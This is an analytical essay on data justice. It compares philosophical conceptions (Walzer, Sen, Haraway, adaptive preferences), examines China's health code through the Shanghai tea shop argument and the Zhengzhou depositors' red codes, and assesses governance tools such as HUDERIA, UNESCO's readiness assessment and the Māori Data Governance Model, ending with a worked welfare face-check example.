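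| Social justice | Need, as groups themselves define it | Members of particular groups | Rights, liberties and capabilities | Lets affected groups decide what to measure and whether to use the system |

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka place COMPAS closest to utilitarianism, because its scores estimate the harm someone might do if released. More accurate scores would satisfy a utilitarian critic, but a defender of fundamental rights would still object that a person cannot contest a computer's calculation of what he is likely to do in the way he can contest a claim about what he has done.

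This pluralism is structured, in that the number of positions is limited and any new position must address the same questions as the others. "Data justice is whatever the ministry decides" would not qualify as a seventh conception, because it does not explain who has a claim to what, or why.

Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka have to treat being human, oddly, as a kind of achievement to fit fundamental rights onto the map. The map also leaves out Ubuntu, the African philosophy in which people become persons through their relations with others, because it covers only Western thought.

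Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka take no stand on which conception is best, and they would rather locate a system on the map than judge it, because "a judgment ends a conversation; a location begins one". But they warn that each conception can go wrong when people take it too far. Zeal for the aggregate good may trample individuals, for example, and commitment to shared values may become a demand for conformity. A thoroughgoing utilitarian would not see the first as a failure. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka can see it as one only by drawing on other conceptions, so they too criticise conceptions from outside.

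### Justice as shared meanings

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer came closer to accepting immunity. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argued that the social meanings of goods determine how a society should distribute them. In his review for *The New York Review of Books*, Ronald Dworkin gives the example of medicine, which Americans understand as something people should receive according to need. Each kind of good belongs to a "sphere" with its own principle of distribution, and injustice occurs when success in one sphere brings advantages in another, as when a rich man bribes a judge.

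Since goods can mean different things in different societies, the standards of justice can vary too. As *Local Justice* in the London Review of Books explains, Walzer doesn't deny that some moral principles might apply to a society that rejects them, but he thinks principles of justice do not. *Society against societies*, a paper on criticism between cultures, quotes his view that a just society lives in a way "faithful to the shared understandings" of its members. For Walzer, good critics show their fellow citizens that they are failing to meet their own standards.

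Such critics know what a practice means to the people who live with it, and they are more likely to be heard than a stranger with a list of universal principles. But Dworkin objected that the meanings are not really shared. As Walzer summarised the objection in his reply in The New York Review of Books, people endlessly contest what goods mean and can resolve their disagreements only by appealing to general principles from outside their traditions.

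The Chinese interviews give Dworkin some support. One of Open Data China's interviewees, the founder of an environmental organisation, believed that the government and the Communist Party define what justice means and point out the right direction for using data. A communication professor thought that justice has no objective standard and that people have to negotiate their views of it, which change over time. It is hard to say which of these is the Chinese understanding. If the government's version counts because the government is the loudest, Walzer's theory leaves the judgement of a society to whoever runs it.

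Walzer gives the best reply in his own book. He argues that when people disagree about the meaning of a good, a just society is faithful to the disagreement and provides channels for expressing it. On this view, a government that censors debate about a data system cannot appeal to the system's shared meaning, because it has stopped people from finding out whether there is one.

Walzer later gave outsiders more scope to judge a society. *Thick and Thin* (1994) begins with his memory of watching marchers in Prague on television in 1989, carrying signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood at once that they wanted impartial enforcement of the law and an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the Party elite, though they might have disagreed with him about how to run a health service. Outsiders may therefore condemn a breach of this "thin" morality, but each society must work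 out the "thick" details for itself.

### Comparing injustices without a complete theory

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen attributes much of the trouble to attempts to describe a perfectly just society. In his lecture *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) argues that we can compare two imperfect arrangements without such a description. A person can prefer a Picasso to a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture, and knowing that Everest is the highest mountain does not help anyone compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley.

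A description of the ideal society would also not be enough to show which of two societies is further from it. One may restrict speech while the other leaves people hungry, and the ideal alone does not determine how much each failing should count.

Sen adds in *The idea of justice*, the book that followed, that the Parisians who stormed the Bastille wanted to remove clear injustices, not to achieve a perfectly just world.

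Sen accepts that some comparisons will remain unsettled, and this is what makes his approach useful for a plural concept. Suppose that a city with an outbreak of disease has four options. It can close a whole district without collecting any data, or it can run a compulsory health code. It can also run the same code with safeguards, namely a right of appeal and a fixed date for deleting the data. Finally, it can run the code and let the police use it against protesters. Three residents with different understandings of data justice might rank the options as follows:

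| Rank | Rights-based | Economic | Resistance-oriented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code with safeguards | Code with safeguards | Closed district |
| 2 | Closed district | Plain code | Code with safeguards |
| 3 | Plain code | Closed district | Plain code |
| 4 | Code used against protesters | Code used against protesters | Code used against protesters |

Here, one option counts as more just than another only if all three residents rank it higher. The four options make six pairs, and the residents agree on how to rank four of those pairs. They rank the code with safeguards above the plain code, and all three other options above using the code against protesters. They disagree about whether closing the district is better than the plain code or the code with safeguards. They therefore agree on the worst option and on an improvement to the plain code, but not on the best option.

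The result depends on whose rankings count. If a police chief is included and ranks the use against protesters first, three of the four agreements disappear. Sen answers that rankings have to survive open public reasoning, including objections from people abroad, so the police chief would have to defend his ranking to the protesters.

A more serious objection concerns injustices that most people do not see. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that when people widely deny that an injustice exists, as they often do with relations between men and women, a critic has to state a clear principle of justice, defend it and show that the society breaks it. This seems right, and it applies to accepted data practices. But the principle may cover only one area of life. A critic can use the principle "Officials may use health data only to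 protect health" to condemn many practices without describing the rest of a just society.

Sen also gives outsiders a reason to speak out against injustice elsewhere. He rejects the view that justice stops at national borders and argues that anyone with the power to reduce an injustice has a reason to do so, even if they gain nothing from it. On this view, a foreign company that supplies the software for a health code could not excuse itself by saying that its own country understands privacy differently.

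*On Sen on comparative justice* also argues that if values are as plural as Sen suggests, justice is one value among many. A system could then be somewhat unjust and still worth having because it saves lives. Its defenders should say so openly instead of stretching the word "justice" to cover every benefit.

### Haraway's two god tricks

The project's idea that knowledge is situated comes largely from the historian of science Donna Haraway. Her *Situated Knowledges* (1988) addresses a problem about science that has the same form as the one about justice. Feminists had shown that supposedly neutral claims came from particular people with particular interests. Haraway wanted to keep that insight and still be able to say that some accounts of the world are better than others.

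She therefore rejects two opposite positions, calling both "god tricks". One is the view from nowhere, whose holder claims to see everything from no particular position. The other is relativism, which she describes as "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". Because relativists declare all positions equal, they don't have to examine any of them closely or answer for their own.

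Haraway's alternative is partial knowledge from people who acknowledge the position they see from and can be held accountable for their claims. They improve it by translating between positions and criticising one another. She sees good reason to trust the view from below more than the view of the powerful, because marginalised people are less likely to mistake one position for the whole truth. But she denies that such positions are "innocent". Outsiders can romanticise them, and the people who hold them need criticism like anyone else.

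Suppose an engineer sees on a screen that a health code is 99 per cent accurate, while a woman stands at a station gate with a red code that nobody will explain. Haraway would want to hear from the woman first, since she knows about a failure that the percentage doesn't show. Haraway would also want other evidence, because the woman can't tell from the gate how many other people have the same problem.

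This is more a method for reaching judgements than a test of whether they are right. It is also not neutral, since Haraway hopes for knowledge that helps to build "worlds less organized by axes of domination". Someone who thinks hierarchy is natural would want an argument for that hope, and would have to look elsewhere for it, for instance to Rawls.

### Wants trimmed to what seems possible

All these positions give some weight to what people accept. But acceptance is weaker evidence if people have limited their wants to what they think they can get. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

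Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers described their health as bad or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, who were generally worse off. The women had presumably learned to expect less, and a government that relied on these answers would have prioritised medical care for the men.

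Something similar may happen with data. Open Data China reports that one workshop participant had never thought about changing the structure of power. The guide's questions made the participant wonder whether it was possible, and then "why not?" A survey taken before the workshop would have recorded no complaint from this person.

The objection is that the idea is paternalistic. It lets a critic easily dismiss anyone who disagrees, by treating greater contentment as a sign of more thorough adaptation. Colonial governments also claimed to know what their subjects would want if they were better informed. In her essay "Minds of Their Own" (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan discussed women of a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They disliked parts of this life but valued the standing it gave them, and they would have lost a good deal by refusing. Narayan concluded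 that they were making a sensible bargain with poor options, and were neither dupes nor prisoners.

One reply is that a critic can condemn the options a person has without overruling her choice. If the women's choices are reasonable given how refusing would harm them, the complaint is about that harm. The remedy is then to make refusing less harmful, and the women could still wear the veil if they liked. Similarly, offering the Shanghai resident a paper certificate as an alternative to the app would not override her approval of the app.

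A defender can also insist on independent evidence of adaptation. Adaptation is a fair diagnosis if people's wants change as soon as they learn of an alternative, but the critic should drop that diagnosis if they still approve when they have a real alternative. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), treats the suspicion of adaptation as a reason to ask people more questions and to work out any remedy with them.

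These replies answer most of the objection, provided that critics also apply the idea of adaptation to their own societies, including to Europeans who click "accept" on every cookie notice.

The evidence from China is mixed. Residents who put up with the health code were angry when housing compounds made them scan their faces, and regulators eventually restricted the practice. These residents were evidently capable of judging compulsory systems, so their acceptance of the health code may be a judgement in its favour. But they may also have accepted it because quarrelling with the state is much riskier than quarrelling with a property manager.

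### The tea shop argument

Several of Open Data China's interviewees went further than accepting the health code, and held it up as a lesson for Western countries. Their main example was a bubble tea shop in Shanghai, about 20 square metres in size, which the city listed as a medium-risk area while life went on around it. Put step by step, the argument is this:

1. The health code uses sensitive personal data without asking for explicit consent, which restricts individual privacy.
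2. With this data, the government can trace infections so finely that it needs to restrict only one small shop.
3. Without it, the government would have to quarantine everyone in the block or district.
4. The freedom that all these people keep matters more than the privacy they give up.
5. An arrangement that protects more freedom for more people in an emergency is more just than the alternative.

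One interviewee, who led work on urban digitisation at an international organisation, concluded that such an arrangement "should be called data justice", even though it might violate the spirit of the GDPR. The argument is itself about liberty, so it cannot be dismissed as a preference for order over liberty.

The contrast with the GDPR is weaker than the interviewee thought. European law does not require consent for every use of personal data. It lets governments process health data to control an epidemic if they have a legal basis and suitable safeguards, and the difference lies in those safeguards.

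The claim that fine-grained data makes small quarantines possible rests on one striking case. Open Data China's study is dated March 2022. On 28 March, Shanghai began a two-stage lockdown that confined most of its 25 million residents, many for about two months. The health code was still running. It may have helped while infections were few, but it could not prevent the mass lockdown it was supposed to make unnecessary.

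The claim about what would have happened without the data depends on the government's own policy of stamping out every outbreak. Under that policy, closing a block was the realistic alternative. Still, it was the same government that would otherwise have taken away the freedom the code preserved. Someone who rejected the policy could accept every step of this argument and still deny that the result was just.

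The biggest gap in the argument is the step from using the data to using it without limits. The code may have had to be compulsory, since infected people who opted out would have made the tracing incomplete. But the argument includes no reason why people could not have had a right of appeal, a date for deletion or a strict ban on other uses, none of which would have changed the size of the tea shop.

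People behind Rawls's veil might well choose the code over closing the district. Any of them could be in the tea shop, but they would be much more likely to be one of the neighbours, and most people could bear a short quarantine with food and medical care. They would insist on the safeguards because they might also be someone the officials disliked.

Walzer and Sen could both judge the code without deciding whether Shanghai was a just city. Walzer would ask what the code meant to the people who used it, and for the interviewees it meant protection from infection in an emergency. If that understanding was widely shared and people were free to dispute it, he would have little reason to call the code unjust. Sen could in any case rank the code below one with safeguards, and could rank it above closing the district if people agreed after open debate.

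Haraway would ask what position the interviewees spoke from. Apart from the specialist in digitisation, the argument's main supporter was a data consultant working for a city government in Taiwan. Both described the tea shop from outside. Nobody in the study reports what happened to the people inside, how they got food or whether they could challenge the decision. Those people might also have supported the arrangement, but the argument is incomplete without their accounts.

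### Red codes in Zhengzhou

A few months later, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the health code against bank depositors. Several small rural banks in Henan had stopped customers from withdrawing their savings in April 2022, and in June depositors from around the country set out for Zhengzhou to demand their money. When they arrived and scanned a code, many found that their health codes turned red, although they had no known contact with an infection. A red code could keep a person off trains and out of hotels, or put them in quarantine.

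There was an outcry on Chinese social media. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that the authorities should use health codes only to prevent epidemics. On 22 June, Zhengzhou's disciplinary commission announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code in the city. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them.

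The commission found that two officials had decided on the red codes without authorisation. Feng Xianbin, who was responsible for social control in the city's epidemic command, lost his posts, and four others received lesser punishments. A national health official said soon afterwards that nobody may change a person's code except for epidemic control.

In this unusual case, Rawls's concept of justice is enough to reach a judgement without any particular conception of justice. Two travellers with the same medical history received different colours because one had money in a certain bank. Even the officials did not publicly claim that a bank account was relevant to infection, so the distinction was arbitrary by anyone's standard.

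Walzer's theory fits the case almost perfectly. Officials used a code from the sphere of public health to gain power in a dispute about savings, and Hu Xijin criticised them as Walzer recommends, by appealing to the code's accepted meaning. An outsider could add that restricting people's movements on a false pretext also violates the thin morality of the Prague marchers. In Sen's terms, all three residents ranked this use of the code last.

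Five of the six conceptions on Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's map give clear grounds for condemning the red codes. A believer in free markets, for instance, would point out that the depositors wanted their own property back. A utilitarian might hesitate if the protest had threatened to start a run on other banks. But she would also have to count the damage to the code system, because people who expect a red code for reasons unrelated to infection will avoid scanning, and the city will miss real infections.

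The depositors knew facts that the announcement left out. The commission that counted the red codes and punished the officials belonged to the same Party that ran the city, and it did not return anyone's savings. In July, depositors protested again in Zhengzhou, outside a branch of the central bank, and men in plain clothes attacked them. The authorities began to repay the smaller deposits only afterwards.

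The official response also left open whether the plan would have been acceptable if superiors had approved it, because the commission's main complaint was that the officials had acted without authorisation. Even with approval, the depositors would have been unable to travel for a reason unrelated to their health, with no independent body to appeal to.

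## Designing governance tools meant for every country

A governance tool is a guide, checklist, impact assessment, standard or treaty meant to steer how people build and use data and AI systems. A tool that guaranteed an appeal against a red health code could have helped the depositors in Zhengzhou, if the city's officials had felt bound by it. Anyone writing a tool for every country has to decide how much to fix in advance and how much to leave to its users.

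Leslie and colleagues could write the Data Justice project's guides around local concerns, such as prices in Shanghai and surveillance in Kampala, or they could promote the same emancipatory understanding of data justice everywhere.

Both choices have drawbacks. Readers in Shanghai would find a guide about prices easy to use, but they would learn little from it about the census or the health code, and a government that disliked criticism would have no reason to object to it. A guide to emancipation would cover those subjects, but readers would first have to learn a foreign vocabulary, and many officials would stop reading. The final version of the guide for policymakers, published in November 2022 after a public consultation, still recommends both approaches.

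A tool might combine them by starting with a complaint people already have and widening the questions from there. The guide's questions had this effect on at least one participant in the Chinese workshops.

### What goes wrong when a tool travels

Urdu has no word for "data", so a translator in Pakistan has to borrow the English word or use one that means information, such as *maloomat*. Replacing "data" with "information" changes the meaning of a question. A woman asked "Who holds information about you?" may think of her identity card and medical file, but not of the locations her phone has recorded.

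The partners in Pakistan and Brazil also had trouble finding an exact equivalent for "equity". "Is this data equitable?" might be translated as "Is this information equal?", and an official could truthfully answer yes because everyone gets the same form. This would not help the homeless tuberculosis patients in Delhi, who had no address to enter on it.

Some difficulties go beyond vocabulary. Open Data China found that questions about identity may mean little in societies that put less weight on the individual, unless the guide connects those questions with power. Respondents elsewhere pointed out that databases easily lose the knowledge of peoples with a mainly oral tradition. If a checklist asks for documented evidence of harm, these peoples will seem to have suffered less than neighbours with written records.

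Authors can test for such failures at little expense by having a second translator turn each question back into English without seeing the original, and by asking a few local people to answer it aloud and explain what they thought it meant. If people understood the question differently from what the authors intended, it needs rewriting, even if the translation is correct word for word.

Readers can also resent a tool that they understand. Gob_Lab, the Chilean partner, warned that the project's analysis of power described some people as oppressors, and that readers in that group were unlikely to recognise themselves. The Indian partner found policymakers reluctant to discuss the subject. Leslie and colleagues accepted the criticism of their academic language but doubted that they could describe data justice without making anyone uncomfortable.

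Politeness should not hide who did the harm. But an official can answer questions like this one without confessing to oppression, and the answers would be more useful than a confession: "Who loses money or freedom if this system is wrong, and who in your office can put it right within a week?"

The most dangerous failure is advice that is good in one country and harmful in another. Many tools recommend a stronger regulator. Suppose a new data-protection authority is allowed to enter any organisation's premises and copy its records. In a country with independent courts, its inspectors might examine a secret risk model like the one in SyRI. Under an authoritarian government, they might copy a human-rights group's membership list and pass it to the police. Leslie and colleagues report this concern and advise readers to consider who will hold the new powers.

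Designers of a governance tool could make that advice more specific by recommending new powers only after asking who appoints the regulator, whether it has ever penalised a ministry, and whether a court can overrule it. Where the answers are poor, the regulator could start with powers over government departments and be required to get a judge's permission before searching anyone else. Such caution would suit Uganda, where one ministry runs the identity register and can suspend the groups that criticise it.

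### Where people can neither leave nor speak

Most tools try to deal with differences between countries by telling officials to consult the people affected. Akbari (2024), in *The politics of data justice*, argues that many of these participatory remedies rest on a choice between "exit" and "voice". The terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1970 that people can respond to a company or organisation that is getting worse by leaving it (exit) or by staying and complaining (voice).

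Consent forms and opt-out buttons let people leave a system (exit), while workshops and public consultations let them try to change it (voice). In the delivery case, the customer has both, since she can order from another app or post an angry review. A courier with rent to pay cannot leave so easily, and a person on a compulsory identity register may have to emigrate to escape it. Voice is useful only if somebody listens and nobody punishes the speaker. Akbari observes that there has been little discussion of what participation means in authoritarian countries.

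Akbari also objects that work on data justice treats people as decision-makers whom datafication has left unchanged. If a database has marked a man in Assam as a probable foreigner, for example, he has to prove that he is a citizen before he can join a consultation on the same footing as other citizens. Akbari regards dehumanisation as integral to datafication and thinks the language of digital harms, privacy and data protection cannot adequately describe it. She draws on Paulo Freire, the Brazilian educator who taught adults to read by discussing the conditions they lived in. Digital literacy lessons could work the same way if people studied who gains from a system as well as how to use it safely.

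Under some governments, a consultation may do harm. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) cites an argument by the political scientist Maerz that authoritarian regimes use online government to simulate participation without becoming accountable. A foreign tool that gives a ministry credit for every workshop would help them do this. Fenton (2023), in *Understanding Civic Participation and Realizing Data Justice*, argues that supposedly democratic processes also exclude citizens, and that researchers should start from social and political injustice rather than from technology.

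People who can neither leave nor speak openly still have some ways to act. Brito Vieira, in *The Great Wall of Silence*, adds silence to Hirschman's model as a core category. This matters in consultations, where officials may mistake frightened or contemptuous silence for contentment. *Exit as Voice* (2025), an article on Russians who emigrated in 2022 in opposition to the war, treats leaving as a way to express dissent when the state has suppressed the others.

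People can also collect their own data. In Iran, they have used a phone app to mark where the morality police were patrolling so that others could take a different street. The map could help a woman get home without being arrested, though it gave users no influence over how the police worked. Akbari (2019), in *Spatial|Data Justice*, presents participation in such "small data" projects as a strategy of resistance, especially in undemocratic countries.

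It does not follow that consultation is useless under every authoritarian government. Chinese riders can usefully tell a platform that its deadlines ignore red lights, and WOUGNET has worked with Uganda's data-protection regulator. The authors of a tool therefore have to judge which subjects people can discuss safely. Where there is serious doubt, they could add these instructions:

- Before any consultation, find out what happened to the last people who publicly opposed a government system. If they are in prison, do not hold a workshop, because the list of who attended is itself dangerous data.
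- Do not count silence, signed consent forms or a small number of complaints as approval.
- Place duties on those who can refuse safely, such as the foreign company that supplies the software or the bank that lends the money.
- Collect less data and delete it sooner, since a later government cannot misuse records that no longer exist.

### One list of rights, applied locally

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, has tried to set common standards by treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles include equality, privacy, transparency and accountability, and people whose rights a system violates must have a remedy. Each government chooses which laws and institutions to use to meet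 these duties.

If some standards of justice hold for every society, a treaty is a sensible place to write them down. At best, couriers in Oslo and Tbilisi could then appeal to the same principle in different courts, and neither government could reply that privacy means something different in its country.

The Council has also produced HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks of a particular AI system. The assessors proceed in four stages:

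1. They gather information about the system's purpose, design and setting to see which rights it might affect. A set of resources called COBRA helps them to do this, as the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* explains.
2. They identify the people affected and consult them.
3. They judge how grave each possible harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could undo it and how likely it is.
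4. They plan how to prevent or repair the harms, and repeat the assessment when the system or its setting changes.

Leslie and several of the same researchers proposed an early version of this work in 2021, and Leslie and colleagues cite it as a source for their practical guidance. The rights-based tool and the data justice guides therefore share some of their origins, although the guides were meant to move beyond an approach centred on individual rights.

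The design's weakness is that governments can remove much of it when they adapt it locally. The Council of Europe describes HUDERIA as guidance without legal effect, which governments may adapt or replace if they still meet their treaty obligations. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security, a term that some governments interpret broadly.

Governments can choose how the treaty's duties apply to private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". If all three become parties, a delivery company could have different duties in each under the same treaty.

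By late October 2026, the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, as BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs ratifications from three members. Moldova, Canada and Israel have told a committee of the Council of Europe (2026) that they are trying to speed up ratification. The treaty would take effect at least three months after the fifth ratification.

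No African country, and none of the countries in the Data Justice project's pilot studies, has signed the treaty or helped to negotiate it. A country outside the Council of Europe that took no part in the talks can join only by invitation, and only once the treaty is in force, so Uganda could not sign today. The listed rights are no less valid in Uganda as a result, but it is awkward for a treaty meant to have global reach that the people with the most experience of identity registers, aid databases and colonial surveys had so little influence on it.

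Governments can use HUDERIA without waiting for the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*, about 90 people from governments, law, technology and civil society attended a training course in June 2025. The Council of Europe (2026) published the method and its supporting resources together in April. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Introduces HUDERIA for AI Risk and Impact Assessments* reports that Norway and Spain have begun pilots. BABL AI sells audits of AI systems, so it has an interest in such assessments becoming common. The pilots will provide stronger evidence if an assessment leads a government to change or abandon a system it wanted.

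### A questionnaire for each country

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, starts from a common framework but studies each country before making recommendations. Its member states, including China, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. The Recommendation rejects the use of AI for mass surveillance and social scoring, but it is not binding.

Governments can then use UNESCO's readiness assessment to find out what they would need to do to follow it. A national team, usually drawn from government, universities, companies and civil society, answers a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technology. The questions are both statistical and descriptive. The team also consults other people, and an expert turns the results into a report with recommendations.

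This design suits countries where the most urgent problem is not the one a foreign author would expect. In rural Cameroon, the team might find that villagers need electricity and internet connections before rules on algorithms. In Uganda, it might find that the law is adequate but the regulator cannot supervise half a million organisations. A universal list of rights does little to help a country decide which problem to fix first.

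The weakness is that the government being assessed helps write the assessment. It can choose friendly experts or describe a law without mentioning that nobody enforces it. The answer to "Does the country have a data-protection law?" would be yes for the Philippines, although large leaks there have gone mostly unpunished. It would be better to ask how many complaints the regulator received last year, how many concerned the state, and how many ended in a penalty.

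The word "readiness" is also a problem, because people in a country that is well prepared for AI might still reasonably decide that they do not want a particular system. That decision would fit better in UNESCO's separate ethical impact assessment, which covers individual systems.

The assessment has reached countries that the Council of Europe's treaty has not. By 2025, UNESCO had begun using it in more than 60 countries, and Chile and Indonesia, where the Data Justice project had partners, had completed it. Chile finished first, and its government updated the national AI policy in 2024. This suggests that the government used the assessment, but it might have updated the policy anyway, and a new policy does not by itself protect people.

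### Separate versions for consumers and people already harmed

Open Data China suggested adapting the guide to different types of reader within a country, as well as to different countries. Leslie and colleagues summarise its proposal as a distinction between "impacted" people, who may suffer harm or disadvantage, and general consumers, who may be affected but do not complain of direct harm. The version for impacted people would serve delivery riders or the migrant families whom the census misses, and the version for consumers would serve people who wonder why a taxi costs more today.

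Intermediaries, such as the professional organisations that most of the workshop groups hoped for, would have to do much of the work. A consumer association could collect screenshots of prices from 1,000 customers and show a regulator a pattern that no single customer could see. The riders' version might explain what records to keep after an accident and who could use them to challenge a deadline.

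People can benefit from this approach without learning the term "data justice" or seeing themselves as victims, so it probably comes closest to fitting how audiences already think.

The division is flawed because it depends on who complains. Hansel, the resigned blogger in Papua, might receive the consumer version because he hardly complained about how the government protected his data. The same would happen to a woman who does not know that a risk score has delayed her benefits. People who are resigned, frightened or badly informed would get the guide least useful to them. A single short guide that begins with prices and ends with questions about power would remove the need to sort readers.

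Intermediaries are vulnerable too, because they can lose touch with the people they represent, or a government can suspend them, as Uganda's did before the 2026 election. Both versions should therefore include at least one route that people can use without an intermediary, such as a form for asking a company or ministry what data it holds.

Leslie and colleagues responded to the proposal by advising authors to consider their audiences, including people who are not developers, policymakers or members of impacted communities. The published guides kept those three categories. In 2024, the Global Partnership on AI partnered with the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Nobody seems to have written the two proposed versions, so the proposal is untested.

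### Tools that Māori wrote for themselves

Māori specialists had found the project's six pillars too generic, and a year after the project ended they had their own tool. *Māori Data Governance Model* (Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues, 2023) sets out how the whole New Zealand public service should govern Māori data. The Model resulted from an agreement between Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, and the Data Iwi Leaders Group, which represents tribal leaders. Māori experts wrote it, while officials focused on how government could implement it.

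The Model has eight *pou*, which its glossary translates as "pillars". They cover staff and skills, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and return, use and reuse, quality, and classification. Participants in the pilot study had wondered whether "pillars" was a Western idea. Since the Model also uses pillars, they probably objected less to the word than to a team in London deciding what the pillars in that study were.

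A government agency works through each pou, comparing its practice with the listed actions and answering guiding questions. The Model also applies to services the agency buys from companies, including face-recognition tools. Kukutai and her co-authors do not want agencies to adopt only the convenient parts, for example by investing in data collection while ignoring data protection.

Authority receives as much attention as data handling. At earlier meetings, many participants wanted a Chief Māori Data Steward with the same standing as the government's own chief data steward. The authors also call for a separate Māori data system outside government, and see the current Model as only a step towards it. They use the image of a double-hulled canoe, with one hull for Māori and one for the government, and complain that the government has so far invested mainly in its own.

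They propose a demanding test of whether people can trust a data system, which is whether it "works for those who have the least trust in government institutions". Anyone designing a governance tool could use this test in any country. Assessors would consider the homeless patient or the Bengali Muslim family instead of the average user, who may be happy with the system.

The best argument for this design is that it settles who chooses the questions before anyone answers them. The authors reviewed frameworks from several countries and learned from First Nations specialists in Canada, but decided for themselves what to adopt.

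Other groups cannot simply copy the Model, because it depends on Te Tiriti o Waitangi and on tribal institutions that can negotiate with ministries. Neither delivery riders nor Muslims in Assam have anything comparable. West (2025), in *Transforming data ecosystems in Aotearoa New Zealand*, argues that no approach to Indigenous data sovereignty applies everywhere, because each is based on a people's own history and law. General principles can still spread. For example, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) now appear in a UNESCO recommendation on open science.

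A more immediate weakness is that no agency has to use the Model. Kukutai and colleagues warned that without proper authority it might become voluntary guidance. Two years later, West found that the use of such frameworks was voluntary and depended largely on the organisations that already controlled the data.

West also describes the best evidence of the Model's practical use. Sterling and colleagues turned the Model into an audit of 24 criteria and applied it to New Zealand's Covid contact-tracing app. The app met seven criteria, partly met eight and failed nine. The audit shows that the Model can reveal specific shortcomings in a system, but not that it changes how agencies build systems, because the government launched the app in 2020, three years before the Model existed.

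On 30 October 2025, Te Kāhui Raraunga, the working arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, added a framework for AI. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) describes its safeguards as regular monitoring for bias, clear accountability, openness about algorithms, and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice emerges. The organisation also wants an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that government agencies use.

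The government has been moving in a different direction. Taiuru (2025) explains in *The Government's AI Framework* that its AI framework for the public service is not binding and that the cabinet agreed on a "light-touch" approach to regulation. Some institutions have voluntarily gone further. Te Papa, the national museum, for example, recognises the requirements of Māori data governance in its *AI Governance Policy* (2025) and mentions Te Kāhui Raraunga's work.

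Local government seems to be further behind. ARANZ, the association of archivists and records managers, claims in a workshop advertisement that no local council has implemented any framework for Māori data sovereignty or governance. This is weak evidence, because anyone advertising training is likely to stress how much people still have to learn, but it is consistent with West's account.

Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology expert, has developed another framework to help communities judge whether an AI system respects tikanga and Māori data sovereignty, according to Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026). Having several Māori frameworks reflects diversity among Māori, but as long as all of them are voluntary, an agency can choose the least demanding one.

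### A face check on welfare payments

A hypothetical case shows what these tools would need to cover. Suppose a million people are entitled to a benefit of $200 a month. To stop impostors from collecting other people's benefits, the ministry requires every claimant to photograph their face with a phone each month. A company's software compares the photo with the one on the claimant's identity card. If they do not match, the payments stop until the claimant visits an office.

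The software wrongly rejects 1 per cent of genuine claimants. There are also 2,000 impostors, and it catches 90 per cent of them.

Genuine claimants stopped: 1,000,000 × 1% = 10,000

Impostors stopped: 2,000 × 90% = 1,800

About 85 per cent of the people who lose their payment are therefore entitled to it, even though the ministry can truthfully say that the software recognises 99 per cent of genuine claimants.

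A rights lawyer would ask whether a law authorises the check, whether it is necessary, whether claimants can appeal, and what the error rate is for each group. Suppose 100,000 of the claimants belong to an Indigenous people, and the software wrongly rejects 4 per cent of them because the company trained it mostly on other faces. That makes 4,000 mistakes, compared with 6,000 among the other 900,000 claimants. The average error rate of 1 per cent conceals the fact that a tenth of the claimants suffer two-fifths of the errors. The lawyer would demand better software, deletion of each photograph after the comparison, and continued payment until a person has reviewed the case.

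An economist would ask who gains and who pays. The check prevents $360,000 of fraud a month. If the company charges five cents per comparison, or about $50,000 in all, the ministry saves $310,000. But if each wrongly rejected claimant loses $20 in fares and wages to visit the office, together they lose $200,000, nearly two-thirds of what the ministry saves, and $2 million in benefits arrives late. The ministry could reimburse them and still save money. An economist with wider interests would also ask whether the company may use a million faces to improve a product it sells elsewhere.

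Someone with a resistance-oriented understanding would ask who wanted the system, who else can search the photographs, and who can shut it down. If the company made its software perfect, the 10,000 mistakes would disappear, along with most of what the lawyer and the economist complained about. But if the ministry kept the photographs, it would still have a new photograph of each of a million poor people every month. After a march against benefit cuts, the police could compare the photographs with film of the crowd, and perfect software would make this easier.

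The Indigenous claimants may also object because a photograph of one person's face may hold information about their family. Māori *moko*, or traditional facial tattoos, for example, can record a person's ancestry. A claimant could consent to the photograph for herself, but her relatives might think the decision was not hers alone.

The three sets of questions overlap, but each also reveals harms that the others easily miss:

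| Harm | Rights questions | Economic questions | Resistance questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine claimants lose a payment | Yes, as an unfair decision | Yes, as lost income | Yes, if the state has long excluded them |
| Claimants pay to correct the ministry's mistakes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| One group suffers more errors | Yes, as discrimination | Only if someone compares costs by group | Yes |
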